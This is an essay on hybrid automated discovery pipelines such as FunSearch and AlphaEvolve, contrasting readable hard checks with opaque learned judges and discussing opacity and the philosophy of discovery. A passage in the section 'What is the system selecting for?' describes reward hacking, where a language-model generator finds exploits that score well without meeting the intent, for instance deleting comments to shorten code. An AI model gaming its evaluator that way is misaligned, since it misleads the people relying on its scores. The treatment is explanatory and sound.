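# Hybrid pipelines combining hard checks with learned judges

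## Generators, checks, judges and what it means for a system to be opaque

Automated discovery systems are programs that search for new algorithms, mathematical constructions, proofs, molecules or scientific hypotheses. They produce many candidates, test them, and keep the few that score well. In some systems, a short program that anyone can read does all the scoring. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch. Other systems also use a trained neural network to judge candidates, and nobody can say in ordinary terms why such a network prefers one candidate to another. Whether this makes the whole system opaque depends on where in the system the network is used and on what we want to know about the result.

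### The loop on a small grid

A chessboard puzzle that Henry Dudeney posed more than a century ago shows how the parts fit together. The goal is to choose as many points as possible on an n × n grid so that no three lie on a straight line of any slope. Each row can hold at most two points, so the maximum is never more than 2n. *Three methods, one problem* (2025), a comparison of classical and AI-driven methods on this puzzle, shows a solution that reaches this limit, with 20 points on a 10 × 10 grid. In *Constraint Satisfaction Programming for the No-three-in-line Problem*, Prellberg (2026) found sets of 2n points for every grid up to 60 × 60. The best general constructions for large grids give only about 3n/2 points.

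A discovery system would go at the puzzle like this. A *generator*, usually a large language model (a neural network trained on text), writes a short program that outputs a list of points. The program and its list are a *candidate*, the word for anything the system proposes and may keep. A test first confirms that every point on the list lies on the grid. It then goes through every three points and asks whether

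$$(x_2-x_1)(y_3-y_1) = (x_3-x_1)(y_2-y_1).$$

If the two products are equal, the points lie on one line. For (1,1), (2,3) and (4,7), both products equal 6, so a candidate that contains these three points fails. Twenty points make 1,140 triples, which a computer can check almost instantly. If no triple fails, the candidate's score is the number of its points.

The candidate and its score then go into the *archive*, the store of tested candidates. To start the next round, the system takes a few of the better candidates from the archive, shows them to the generator and asks for an improvement. An early candidate might use a construction by Paul Erdős that places one point per column along a parabola whose heights wrap around at a prime number. With the prime 7, that puts seven points on the 10 × 10 grid. A later candidate might start from those seven and add points wherever they don't complete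 a line. Novikov and colleagues describe the whole cycle in six lines of pseudocode: sample from the archive, build the prompt, get a change from the model, apply it, run the evaluation, store the result.

### Hard checks and learned judges

The test on triples is a *hard check*, a test whose rule is fixed and readable. A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof, is also a hard check. A laboratory measurement counts too if a stated rule turns the reading into a decision ("keep the molecule if the signal exceeds 50"). A hard check tests whether a candidate meets the *specification*, the written statement of what the candidate must satisfy. Here, the specification requires points of the 10 × 10 grid with no three on a line.

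A *learned judge* is a trained model that scores, ranks, accepts or rejects candidates, and whose results nobody can explain by reading its parameters, the numbers set during training. On the grid, it might be a network trained on thousands of half-finished point sets to predict how many more points can be added to each.

The triple test differs from a learned judge because a person can state it in a sentence and work out in advance what it will do with a new candidate. Both can be repeatable, since a network with fixed parameters and no randomness returns the same grade every time. A hard check can also contain a neural network without becoming a learned judge. Novikov and colleagues allow for scoring functions that train a machine-learning model and measure how well it does. The system is then testing an opaque model, but the rule it applies, "score = share of test images labelled correctly",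 is as readable as any other.

*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) credits AlphaEvolve's long, stable runs to scoring based on the results of running a program rather than the subjective opinion of people or language models. The best hard checks fit this description, but a pass from some hard checks is much stronger evidence than a pass from others. Two terms from logic help describe the difference. A check is *sound* if it never passes a candidate that violates the specification, and *complete* if it passes every candidate that satisfies it.

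The triple test is both, because grid coordinates are whole numbers and a computer multiplies whole numbers exactly. With decimal coordinates, the test can fail. The points (0,0), (0.1, 0.3) and (1,3) all lie on the line y = 3x, but ordinary computer arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004 for 0.1 × 3 and 0.3 for 1 × 0.3, so the test doesn't detect that the points are on one line. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* when they used AlphaEvolve to look for points and lines that meet as often as possible. They restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes and intercepts, which makes the test exact but excludes configurations that no whole-number grid contains.

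A check can also be sound without being complete. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) train a language model to write programs together with proofs that the programs are correct, and use a verifier called Verus to check them. Any program that passes meets its specification on every permitted input, but Verus also rejects some correct programs. The researchers therefore train the model only on programs that pass, since penalising failures would sometimes punish a correct answer.

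Test suites are a weaker kind of hard check. Wilf and colleagues give the example of a sorting program tested on the lists [1,2,3], [] and [3,2,2,1]. A program that has memorised those three answers and returns nonsense for every other list passes. In the terms above, the suite is unsound because it accepts this program, but complete because it accepts every correct one. (Programmers use "incomplete" differently, to describe a test suite that leaves out some inputs.) On the grid, a check that looked only along rows, columns and diagonals would also be unsound, because it would accept the collinear points (1,1), (2,3), (4,7). Georgiev and colleagues saw this problem in practice. When their check replaced a condition on a whole range, such as "this function is positive everywhere", with a discrete version, the search sometimes found candidates that passed the check but failed the original condition.

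When a measurement is noisy, the rule is still fixed and readable, but the reading varies. The same molecule can pass one day and fail the next, so the check is neither sound nor complete. Selecting the highest reading makes this worse. Suppose a thousand candidates are equally good and each reading has a random error with standard deviation σ. The system keeps the candidate with the highest reading, which will on average be about 3.2σ above the true value. Measuring that candidate again exposes the error but requires another experiment. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes a similar problem in software, where the scores in some runs creep upward by chance without real progress.

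### Opacity

Most of the later literature on opacity starts from a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, by nature, could never know them all. His main example is computer simulation. In an agent-based simulation, many simple simulated individuals interact, and they can produce large-scale patterns that appear only when someone runs the simulation. No human can follow the computation that leads to these patterns.

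The definition leaves open what counts as relevant, which Humphreys says depends on the kind of process. One mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another considers too trivial to write down. Philosophers have also long argued over whether the user of an instrument must know what goes on inside it to trust the display.

Later writers disagree about what makes a process opaque. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, objects that accounts in this tradition trace opacity to the knower's limitations, although some of it has other sources. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, adds a time limit, so that a process is opaque if whoever has to decide cannot survey its steps in time. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks speed is irrelevant, because even the simplest calculation on a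 modern computer runs too fast to watch, and anyone can go through the code and the logs afterwards. She grants that this might take longer than a lifetime for a big enough program. That concession matters more than speed for discovery systems, because a patient person can reconstruct what happened to one candidate, but hardly what happened to all the thousands in a run.

Creel also divides transparency into three forms. Algorithmic transparency, which she also calls functional transparency, is knowledge of the general rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs. It is often missing in genetic programming, a technique that evolves programs by random mutation and recombination. The program it selects may work well but be so long and unintuitive that nobody can tell which algorithm it carries out.

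Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Her example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, whose scientists implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and compared the results. The comparison exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, although they knew which model the code was supposed to compute. Run transparency, finally, is knowledge of what happened on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes and corrupt their data, and reading the source code would not reveal this.

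Creel argues that a system can have any one of these without the others, as a learned judge illustrates. Its engineers can print every parameter, log every multiplication in a given run, and trace a verdict through the network layer by layer, but they cannot state the rule that links a candidate's features to a high grade. The triple test has all of them, since its rule fits on one line, its code fits on half a page, and anyone who doubts a particular run can repeat it on another machine.

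### Three questions

If opacity means not knowing what is relevant, then whether a system is opaque depends on the question being asked. People ask at least three different questions about a discovery system, and an opaque part can leave one of them unanswered while the others have good answers.

The 1,140 comparisons are the reason to believe the result for 20 points on the 10 × 10 grid, whether the points came from a language model or a lucky guess. Georgiev and colleagues also relied on a check that didn't depend on the source, in a harder case. AlphaEvolve had found a family of geometric constructions, and a second AI system had written a proof of a formula for their size. To be certain of the proof, the researchers had a third system rewrite it in Lean, a language with its own proof checker. The checker's result didn't depend on any of the three AI systems, all of which were opaque.

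Knowing why a search went where it did matters most when it finds less than people hoped for. Georgiev and colleagues describe a related puzzle in which no three points may form an isosceles triangle. On the 64 × 64 grid, the record was 110 points. The team that set it had guessed from smaller grids that 112 should be possible, but failed to find such a set in many months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one within days, after its users advised it to look for near-symmetric sets with most points close to the edge. Anyone could have verified the 110-point set, but they could not have learned from that check why the search had missed 112.

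The same problem is worse when a learned judge discards candidates. The Large Hadron Collider's detectors register 600 million particle collisions a second, and sorting algorithms throw away all but about 100 of them. According to Creel, physicists on one of the experiments considered giving this job to deep neural networks, whose decisions nobody could reconstruct, and some of their colleagues called the prospect "a nightmare". Physicists could still study the collisions the network kept, but they couldn't find out what the rejected ones had in common, because those data would be gone.

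*What is the system selecting for?* Suppose the specification required only that no three points lie on a line, omitting the grid by mistake, and the test checked exactly that. Any number of points on a parabola, such as (1,1), (2,4), (3,9) and (4,16), would pass, because a straight line meets a parabola at most twice. Such a candidate is an *exploit*, meaning that it scores well without doing what the check was meant to measure. This is also called reward hacking. A sound check doesn't prevent it, because soundness is relative to the specification, and here the specification is incomplete. Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, a guide for AlphaEvolve users, warns of a more ordinary case. If the score rewards short code, the language model may delete the comments, which shortens the file but makes it harder to read.

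### Where a judge can sit

Many learned judges are *surrogates*, models that predict the outcome of a more resource-intensive test. Others grade a quality that no one has managed to put into a formula. Novikov and colleagues give the example of a program's simplicity. AlphaEvolve's users can have a language model grade it, then either add the grade to the other scores or discard the programs that fall short. Both arrangements use the same judge to grade the same quality, but at different places in the system. A judge can occupy any of five places, and one system may have judges in several of them.

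- Before the hard check, as a *pre-filter*: the judge decides which candidates go on to the test, and its *recall* is the share of good candidates that it lets through.
- After the hard check, as a *veto*: the judge looks only at candidates that have passed, and can remove them but never add any.
- Inside the score: the judge's grade enters the total that decides which candidates the system keeps and shows to the generator.
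- In place of the hard check: the judge alone accepts or rejects.
- As reviewer of the specification: the judge compares the written statement of the task with what its author meant, and leaves the candidates to the hard check.

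## Systems scored by a fixed program: FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's FunSearch has no learned judge in any of these five places. A language model proposes programs, and ordinary code does everything else. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced it in December 2023 in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. Their best-known result concerns a problem related to the no-three-in-line puzzle.

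### FunSearch on the cap set problem

The cap set problem is to find the largest cap set, a set of grid points with no three on a line. The grid can have any number of axes, each with three positions numbered 0, 1 and 2, and lines wrap around from one side to the other. A point is written as a string of digits, one per axis. Three different points lie on a line exactly when their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position, as with 00, 11 and 22, or 01, 12 and 20. In two dimensions the largest cap set has four points, and mathematicians know the maximum only up to dimension six. In dimension eight the grid has 6,561 points, and the largest cap set known before FunSearch contained 496.

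The user gives FunSearch a short program in three parts, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues call `priority`, `solve` and `evaluate`. The `priority` function takes a point and returns a number. The `solve` function sorts the points by that number and goes down the list, adding each point to the set unless it would complete a line. The `evaluate` function checks the finished set again and returns its size, or no score if the set contains a line. The generator may rewrite only `priority`, while `evaluate` and `solve`, which is the *skeleton*, stay fixed for the whole run.

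At the start, priority returns 0 for every point, so all the points tie. If solve takes them in dictionary order, it keeps exactly the points whose digits are all 0 or 1, which gives 256 points in dimension eight. It rejects any point that contains a 2 because that point completes a line with two earlier points, one with its 2s changed to 0s and the other with them changed to 1s (021 lies on a line with 001 and 011). FunSearch improved on 256 only by changing the order in which solve considers the same 6,561 points.

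With this arrangement, a bad priority function can make the set small but never invalid. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2025) rebuilt FunSearch for working mathematicians in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery*. They expect it to be most useful in such "hard-soft" settings, where the model's code can be imprecise because a rigorous function monitors it.

To get a new candidate, FunSearch puts two priority functions from the archive in a prompt, the worse one first, followed by the header of a third function with no body. The generator, a Google code-writing model called Codey with no extra training on the problem, writes the missing body. One of about 150 evaluator processes then runs the result. FunSearch discards programs that crash, run too long or return invalid output, and stores the rest with their scores.

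The archive consists of several *islands*, populations of programs that evolve separately. Every four hours FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. A run therefore doesn't get stuck on one mediocre idea. Within an island, programs with identical scores on every test input form a cluster, and the probability of drawing from cluster *i*, with score $s_i$, is

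$$P_i = \frac{\exp(s_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/T)}.$$

When the temperature T is low, FunSearch draws nearly all programs from the best clusters. It lowers T as the island fills up, then resets it and repeats. Within a cluster, shorter programs are more likely to be drawn. These rules are as readable as the check, so the generator is the only opaque part of FunSearch.

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in dimension eight. The results in the paper took on the order of a million samples from the language model, and only 4 of 140 runs reached 512 points. The set is easy to verify because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer only has to check that the third point is not in the set for each of the 130,816 pairs.

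In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024), Dean and Naibo explain why such a quick check is enough. They classify the result as a statement of low logical complexity, roughly "there is an object with this property", where a finite computation confirms the property. One can prove such a statement just by exhibiting the object. FunSearch can't prove in the same way that no cap set in dimension eight has 513 points, because that claim is about every possible set.

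### What people learned from the code

Because the candidate was a program and not just a list of 512 points, the researchers could study why the set was so large. The evolved function changed a point's priority depending on whether certain pairs of positions, such as the second and the last, held the same digit. The researchers used this pattern to write out the whole set by hand as four groups of 128 points. One group contains the points that have no zeros and match in at least two of three such pairs.

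Reading the code helped more in a related problem. Mathematicians use *admissible sets* to combine small cap sets into large ones, which gives a lower bound on how fast the largest cap sets grow with the dimension. The best lower bound was 2.2180 per dimension, and FunSearch's first admissible set raised it to 2.2184. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then noticed that the code treated the twelve coordinates as four groups of three. They checked that the set stayed the same when they rotated the coordinates within any group, and restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. This made the search space much smaller, so the search could go to higher dimensions, and the bound rose to 2.2202. About four fifths of the total improvement came after people had read the program. The upper bound is 2.756, so the problem remains wide open.

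They offer two reasons why the code is readable. FunSearch favours short programs, and a language model trained on code written by people tends to write in a similar style. Genetic programming, Creel's example of a method whose products nobody understands, has no such model.

Ellenberg and colleagues had more mixed results on the puzzle that forbids isosceles triangles. Their evolved functions almost always preferred points near the edge of the grid. Points that are far apart are less likely to form an isosceles triangle, but the mathematicians admit that this hadn't occurred to them until they saw the functions. They then joined opposite edges of the grid so that it had no boundary. A function evolved on a 9 × 9 grid still beat a random ordering on much larger ones. Something had carried over, but the mathematicians write that "we are not sure what it is", even though they could read the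 code and had a map of the priorities it assigned.

### How AlphaEvolve extends the loop

FunSearch evolves a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines. AlphaEvolve, which appeared in May 2025, evolves whole files of several hundred lines in any programming language, and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions.

The user again writes an evaluate function, which takes a candidate and returns one or more named scores, where higher is better. Comments in the code mark the blocks that the language model may change. Each prompt contains the program to improve, several earlier programs from the archive with their scores, and instructions. The user can add equations or whole research papers to the instructions. The model can also write some of the instructions, which AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate archive. The model outputs edits, each containing an exact passage of the existing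 code and its replacement. The version that Novikov and colleagues describe used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.

AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on testing one candidate program. Users can therefore arrange the tests as an *evaluation cascade*. A new program first runs on a small scale, which exposes broken code, and then goes through increasingly difficult tests. It reaches each stage only if it did well enough in all the earlier ones.

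A cascade does the same job as a pre-filter, but with fixed rules instead of a trained model. It can also make the same kind of mistake, by rejecting a program that does poorly on small cases but would have been excellent on large ones. But the user can look up which threshold the program missed, lower it and rerun the test.

### Forty-eight multiplications

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is about multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies pairs of numbers 64 times. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method both on the blocks and within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

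Methods of this kind all have the same form. To multiply A by B, they compute R products, each of which multiplies a weighted sum of A's entries by a weighted sum of B's entries. Every entry of the answer is then a weighted sum of the R products. If u, v and w are the three sets of weights, the method is correct exactly when

$$\sum_{r=1}^{R} u_{r,a}\, v_{r,b}\, w_{r,c} = T_{abc}$$

for all a, b and c. Each index runs over the 16 entries of a matrix. $T_{abc}$ is 1 if entry a of A times entry b of B belongs in entry c of the answer, and 0 if it doesn't. The table T of all these values is a *tensor*, a matrix with three indices instead of two. There are 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096 equations to satisfy, and the aim is to satisfy them with the smallest possible R.

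AlphaEvolve evolved a program that searches for the weights. It began with a standard method that adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error in the equations. This method often stops at values like 0.4998, which leave a tiny error, but the algorithm must be exact. The evaluator therefore rounds every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer and rebuilds the tensor from the rounded values. The product of three half-integers is a multiple of 1/8, which a computer stores exactly, so the problem with 0.1 × 3 can't arise. If all 4,096 entries match the original, the algorithm is correct for every pair of matrices. The score depends on the lowest R the program reaches and how often it reaches it from different random starting points.

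The best program reached R = 48, using complex numbers as weights. For 56 years, 49 multiplications had been the fewest in any known method that works for real and complex numbers and can be applied recursively to larger matrices. Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on 54 combinations of matrix sizes. It beat the record in 14, tied it in 38 and fell short in two.

The rounding makes this check sound but incomplete, since it rejects a correct algorithm whose weights are, say, thirds or square roots. This may have mattered in one of the two failures, a 4 × 4 matrix times a 4 × 9 matrix, where AlphaEvolve's algorithm needed 108 multiplications and the record is 104. The record comes from a paper by Smirnov, who asks in the title whether the solution is "irreducibly irrational"; if it is, the evaluator would have rejected it.

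### Records, and a rule for data centres

On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction for about 75% and improved on it for about 20%. In eleven dimensions, for instance, it arranged 593 equal spheres so that all of them touch a central one without overlapping, up from the previous record of 592.

How much a reader can learn from these results depends on how the user sets up the search. Georgiev and colleagues, who later tested 67 problems, mostly used what they call search mode. Each candidate is a search program with a fixed time limit, perhaps 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. Each program starts from the best object found so far, so several specialised programs, run one after another, often contribute to the final record. One call to the language model can start a search through millions of objects that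 takes little compute. The drawback is that people can't easily interpret the programs, though they can still study the resulting object.

In generalizer mode, the same program has to work for every size of the problem, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but a successful program amounts to a general construction. One such program constructed Nikodym sets. For every point of a finite space, a Nikodym set contains a line through that point, except possibly the point itself. The program's construction was too complicated to analyse well, so the researchers simplified it by hand and found a better one. One of them, Terence Tao, wrote a separate paper about it.

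The clearest example of readable output comes from Google's data centres. Borg, the system that assigns computing jobs to machines, can leave a machine with plenty of free memory and no free processor time, or the other way round, and the leftover capacity goes to waste. An early version of AlphaEvolve looked for a better rule for choosing among the machines that have room for a job. Its evaluator was a simulator that replayed past workloads. The winning rule gives each machine the score

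$$-\left(c + m + \frac{m}{c} + \frac{c}{m}\right),$$

where c is the fraction of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the fraction of its free memory. Borg prefers the machine with the highest score. If a job would take half of each, the score is −(0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) = −3. If it would take 80% of the processor capacity and 20% of the memory, the score is −(0.8 + 0.2 + 0.25 + 4) = −5.25. The rule thus favours machines on which the job would use up both resources evenly, and anyone with a pocket calculator can predict what it will do.

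Google tested the rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it across all its data centres, where it recovers 0.7% of computing capacity on average. Novikov and colleagues write that they preferred AlphaEvolve to deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the same choices, because AlphaEvolve's code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. Since the more readable option also performed better, the comparison doesn't show how much performance Google would have given up for readability.

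### What stays out of sight

An auditor of an AlphaEvolve run can read the evaluate function, the scores and the winning code. Because the code is readable, people can also test it more strictly than the search did. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of a Google language model, the evaluator compared each modified version with the original on random inputs, which can miss an error. Human experts then confirmed that the final code was correct for all possible inputs, which would have been very hard to do for a neural network.

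Nobody can tell why the generator proposed a particular edit. The model may write a few sentences justifying it, but the evaluator tests only the code, so the edit's survival doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to search for one family of Nikodym sets in two dimensions, and at first it found only constructions well short of the best known. When they ran it again and included in the prompt the size known to be possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that size. The number may have led the model to use a technique from its training data, or it may only have made the edits less cautious. The archive records only the proposals and their scores, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

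A failed search is therefore hard to interpret, because a single added sentence might have changed the outcome.

Readable code does not always produce a system that people can understand. In a progress report of May 2026, Novikov and colleagues list several neural networks that AlphaEvolve improved. DeepConsensus, which corrects errors in DNA sequencing, now leads to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. Another network, which plans the flow of power through an electricity grid, finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. An engineer can read the changes that AlphaEvolve made, but the networks remain as opaque as before. Engineers can also verify a circuit without finding its design intuitive. The same report quotes Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, on one "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of AI chips.

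### No evaluator, no search

Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best under three conditions: there is an efficient evaluator, its score registers small improvements, and the user can isolate the part of the program that should evolve. They exclude theorem proving because it doesn't meet the second condition. A proof checker is an excellent evaluator, but it rejects a proof with one gap just as it rejects complete nonsense, so its output doesn't show whether a search is getting closer.

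AlphaEvolve relaxes the third condition a good deal, but not the first. Novikov and colleagues say its main limitation is the need for an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that require experiments by hand. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) argues more generally that acceptance by a reliable evaluator is strong evidence, but a science that depends on it can cover only the domains that have evaluators.

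Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to companies, but according to its *Quantify the optimization target*, the tool still can't search for solutions whose quality a person has to judge by hand. The customer writes the evaluator and runs it on machines of their choice, and AlphaEvolve only sends programs and receives scores. An evaluation should take about ten minutes or less, compared with the 100 hours allowed in the original paper.

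Google Cloud's *Logical architecture of an evaluation harness for AlphaEvolve* recommends three gates. The first checks for syntax errors and security violations without running the program, and penalizes a failure by around a trillion points. The second runs functional tests and penalizes the program according to how many it fails, so that a nearly correct program scores higher than one that fails most tests. Only correct programs reach the third, which measures what the customer cares about, such as speed. The other guide recommends a hard gate on correctness as the main defence against exploits, so that no amount of speed can make up for an incorrect program. The two recommendations are compatible only if the penalty for failing a single test is larger than anything a program could gain by being fast.

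### The option to let a model grade

AlphaEvolve depends on fixed evaluators, but from the start it has also let users have a language model grade properties such as simplicity. Google Cloud explains that when an evaluator returns several scores, the archive keeps the best program for each score and draws on all of these programs for new prompts. If the grades are added to the scores, a program could therefore stay in the archive, and serve as a model for later ones, only because a language model gave it a high grade for simplicity. If the user instead discards programs with poor grades, the judge can only reject programs. Novikov and colleagues measured what other parts of AlphaEvolve contributed by removing them one at a time, but they report no such test of the grading and say that they haven't optimised the system for it.

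Google Cloud's current guide is more cautious than the paper. It warns against using a language model's grades directly as the score during a search, because they are slow and noisy and the search soon starts exploiting them. It advises customers to distil the grades into a fixed function first. For matters of taste, it suggests showing an expert pairs of candidates, asking which is better, and fitting a logistic regression to the answers. The regression converts a weighted sum of a candidate's features into a probability that the expert would prefer that candidate.

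The advice removes noise from the score, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can understand the score. A regression on three named features, such as length, number of branches and depth of nesting, has three weights that a person can read and dispute, so it counts as a hard check. If the features come from inside a neural network, or if the fixed function is itself a network that imitates the language model's grades, the result is a learned judge without the randomness.

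Novikov and colleagues also suggest using a judge much earlier, with language models commenting on high-level ideas before AlphaEvolve turns to code and automatic scoring. They call this a natural next step after Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes and ranks scientific hypotheses in ordinary language, showed that models can give useful feedback on ideas that no program can test. If AlphaEvolve dropped the ideas that the models judged weak, the models would act as a pre-filter, and those ideas would never be scored.

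## Judges that decide what gets tested: the argument and the arithmetic

When a pre-filter rejects a candidate, the hard check never runs on it, so nobody finds out whether the rejection was a mistake. However, the arrangement has a guarantee that holds no matter how opaque the judge is, and it can be proved in one line.

### Why a bad judge can't let in a bad result

Suppose a system accepts a candidate only if a learned judge J and a hard check V both pass it. Let J and V also stand for the sets of candidates that they pass, and let S be the set of all candidates that meet the specification. The system accepts the candidates that lie in both J and V, and if V is sound, then

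$$J \cap V \subseteq V \subseteq S.$$

Every accepted candidate is in both V and J, and soundness means that V lies inside S, so every accepted candidate meets the specification. The proof assumes nothing about J, so the guarantee holds whether the judge is accurate, random or adversarial. The order of the check and the judge doesn't matter either, so the guarantee also covers a judge that vetoes candidates after the check.

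On the no-three-in-line grid, a list with three points on a line fails the triple test however highly J rated it.

The guarantee depends on requiring every accepted candidate to pass both V and J. If V is slow, a team may be tempted to skip the test for candidates that J grades very highly, but the accepted set can then include candidates that V would reject. V must also test exactly the candidate that the system keeps, by a rule that J can't change. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a judge that does more than filter, such as one that tidies up a program after the test or picks the inputs on which V runs it.

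J can still waste a test by passing a bad candidate, which V then rejects, or miss a discovery by rejecting a good one. Adding J therefore keeps a sound system sound but usually makes a complete system incomplete.

The guarantee also applies only to individual accepted candidates. Suppose a team reports that none of 10,000 constructions beat the record, but J rejected 9,000 of them untested. The only evidence about those 9,000 is the output of an opaque network, and the soundness of V doesn't help because V was never run on them.

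### Discovery and justification

Philosophers of science have long separated the *context of discovery*, how somebody came to an idea, from the *context of justification*, the reasons for believing it. They usually trace the distinction to Hans Reichenbach in 1938. Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, illustrates it with the chemist August Kekulé, who said he pictured the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. The dream is not evidence for or against the ring structure.

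*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies the distinction to neural networks. Opacity is a serious problem if a network's output is itself the claim that needs support, because nobody can examine the reasons behind it. If the output only points people to a hypothesis that they then establish by other means, opacity does no harm to the result.

The main example comes from knot theory. A mathematical knot is a closed loop in space, and an invariant is a property that stays the same when you bend the loop without cutting it. Some invariants describe the geometry of the space around the knot, while others are algebraic, such as a number called the signature. Mathematicians suspected the two kinds were connected but didn't know how.

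In work published in 2021, Alex Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict a knot's signature from its geometric invariants. Its accuracy of about 78% suggested that the two were connected. They then measured how strongly the network's error responded to each input. It responded most to three: the longitudinal translation λ, and the real and imaginary parts of the meridional translation μ, a complex number. The mathematicians combined these into a new quantity, the real part of λ/μ, which they called the natural slope, and conjectured how it relates to the signature. They used standard computational methods to construct knots that violated the conjecture, then revised it and proved the revised version.

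The network doesn't appear in the proof, so readers can check every step without trusting neural networks. Likewise, checking the 512 points of FunSearch's cap set requires no trust in language models.

One could object that measuring the network's response to each input is a way of interpreting it, so the network was not really opaque. Duede replies that the inputs were readable all along. The mathematicians could have tried combinations of them one by one to see which best predicted the signature. This would have been slower but equally informative.

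Aftershock prediction is a second example. The best theory of where aftershocks follow an earthquake scored 0.583, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. A neural network scored 0.85. Researchers compared the network's output with known physical quantities and found three, previously thought irrelevant, that explained nearly all the variation in the predictions. Any improved theory built on these quantities must be judged by its own predictions and its fit with known physics. This test is separate from the network, but much weaker than a proof. The network's opacity does less harm when the separate test is better.

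Mizrahi turns the same idea into a rule that, until black boxes become explainable, scientists should use them for discovery and never for justification. The rule allows a pre-filter only if nobody counts its verdicts as evidence. A report that a search "found nothing" breaks the rule if most of the rejections came from a pre-filter.

The network in Duede's knot example drew attention to three invariants but, unlike a pre-filter, discarded nothing, so anyone could go on studying the others. The example supports the part of the acceptance argument about results that get through, but has little bearing on those that don't.

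### Reasons for pursuing an idea

Several philosophers have since asked whether scientists can choose what to pursue without reasons. Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, discuss Duede's suggestion that a network's accuracy on data held back from training is enough to guide pursuit. They think this is on the right track but incomplete, because a network can do well on held-back data by using shortcuts that fail elsewhere, or scientists may apply it to cases unlike those it was trained on. Biologists who work with AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, consider both its test scores and whether a prediction fits what they know about how such proteins fold.

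Their own account treats pursuit as an investment. The worth of pursuing a hypothesis H is

$$P(H) = \mathrm{EEV}(H) - \mathrm{EPC}(H),$$

the expected epistemic value minus the expected practical cost. Both are averages over three outcomes, namely that scientists end up accepting H, rejecting it or remaining undecided. A network can raise the value by suggesting ideas that are more plausible or more fruitful, or it can lower the cost.

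Reducing the resources needed to investigate some hypotheses can be enough to change a research agenda. Suppose H₁ is the most valuable of a hundred hypotheses and all take the same resources to investigate. If a network then greatly reduces the resources needed for the other 99, it may be rational to pursue some of them instead of H₁, although H₁ is as valuable as before.

Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness". AlphaFold sometimes predicts a definite shape for a stretch of protein that has no stable shape, and biologists who believe the prediction may plan fruitless experiments. In the acceptance argument, this corresponds to J passing a bad candidate. V catches the mistake, but doing so uses up an experiment.

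Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, also worries about rejections. The paper is about systems that recommend research topics. Many of these systems learn from published papers what scientists are likely to study next. Scientists' choices depend on funding, fashion and personal connections, so a high score may only mean that a topic is popular. An unpopular topic isn't necessarily worth recommending either. The systems need an independent standard of what is worth pursuing, which their developers haven't supplied. Khosrowi calls it *misdirection* when a system steers people towards worthless projects, and *foreclosure* when it keeps them from worthwhile projects that they would otherwise have pursued. These correspond to J's two mistakes, except that no hard check can settle whether a topic was worth pursuing.

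In *Sins of inquiry*, DiMarco and Khalifa base their account of which pursuits are worthwhile on whether people can criticise them. Critics can attack an opaque judge's training data or track record, but not its reasons for rejecting a particular idea, because nobody knows them.

The strength of the objection depends on what the judge is rejecting. If a system discards 9,000 of the 10,000 programs that a language model wrote in an afternoon, it doesn't need a separate reason for each, because a good track record is a reason for the policy as a whole. A funding agency choosing among twelve proposals does need a reason for each rejection, since twelve cases make a poor track record and a rejection can end a line of work for years. Automated discovery systems are mostly in the first situation, so for them the objection becomes a demand to know the judge's error rates, which also determine whether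 the judge saves any money.

### What a pre-filter saves

Charles Sanders Peirce, whom Curtis-Trudel and colleagues quote, wrote that hypotheses arrive in an "overwhelming flood" and that testing each one takes so many resources that economy outweighs every other consideration. One can calculate the economy of a pre-filter exactly.

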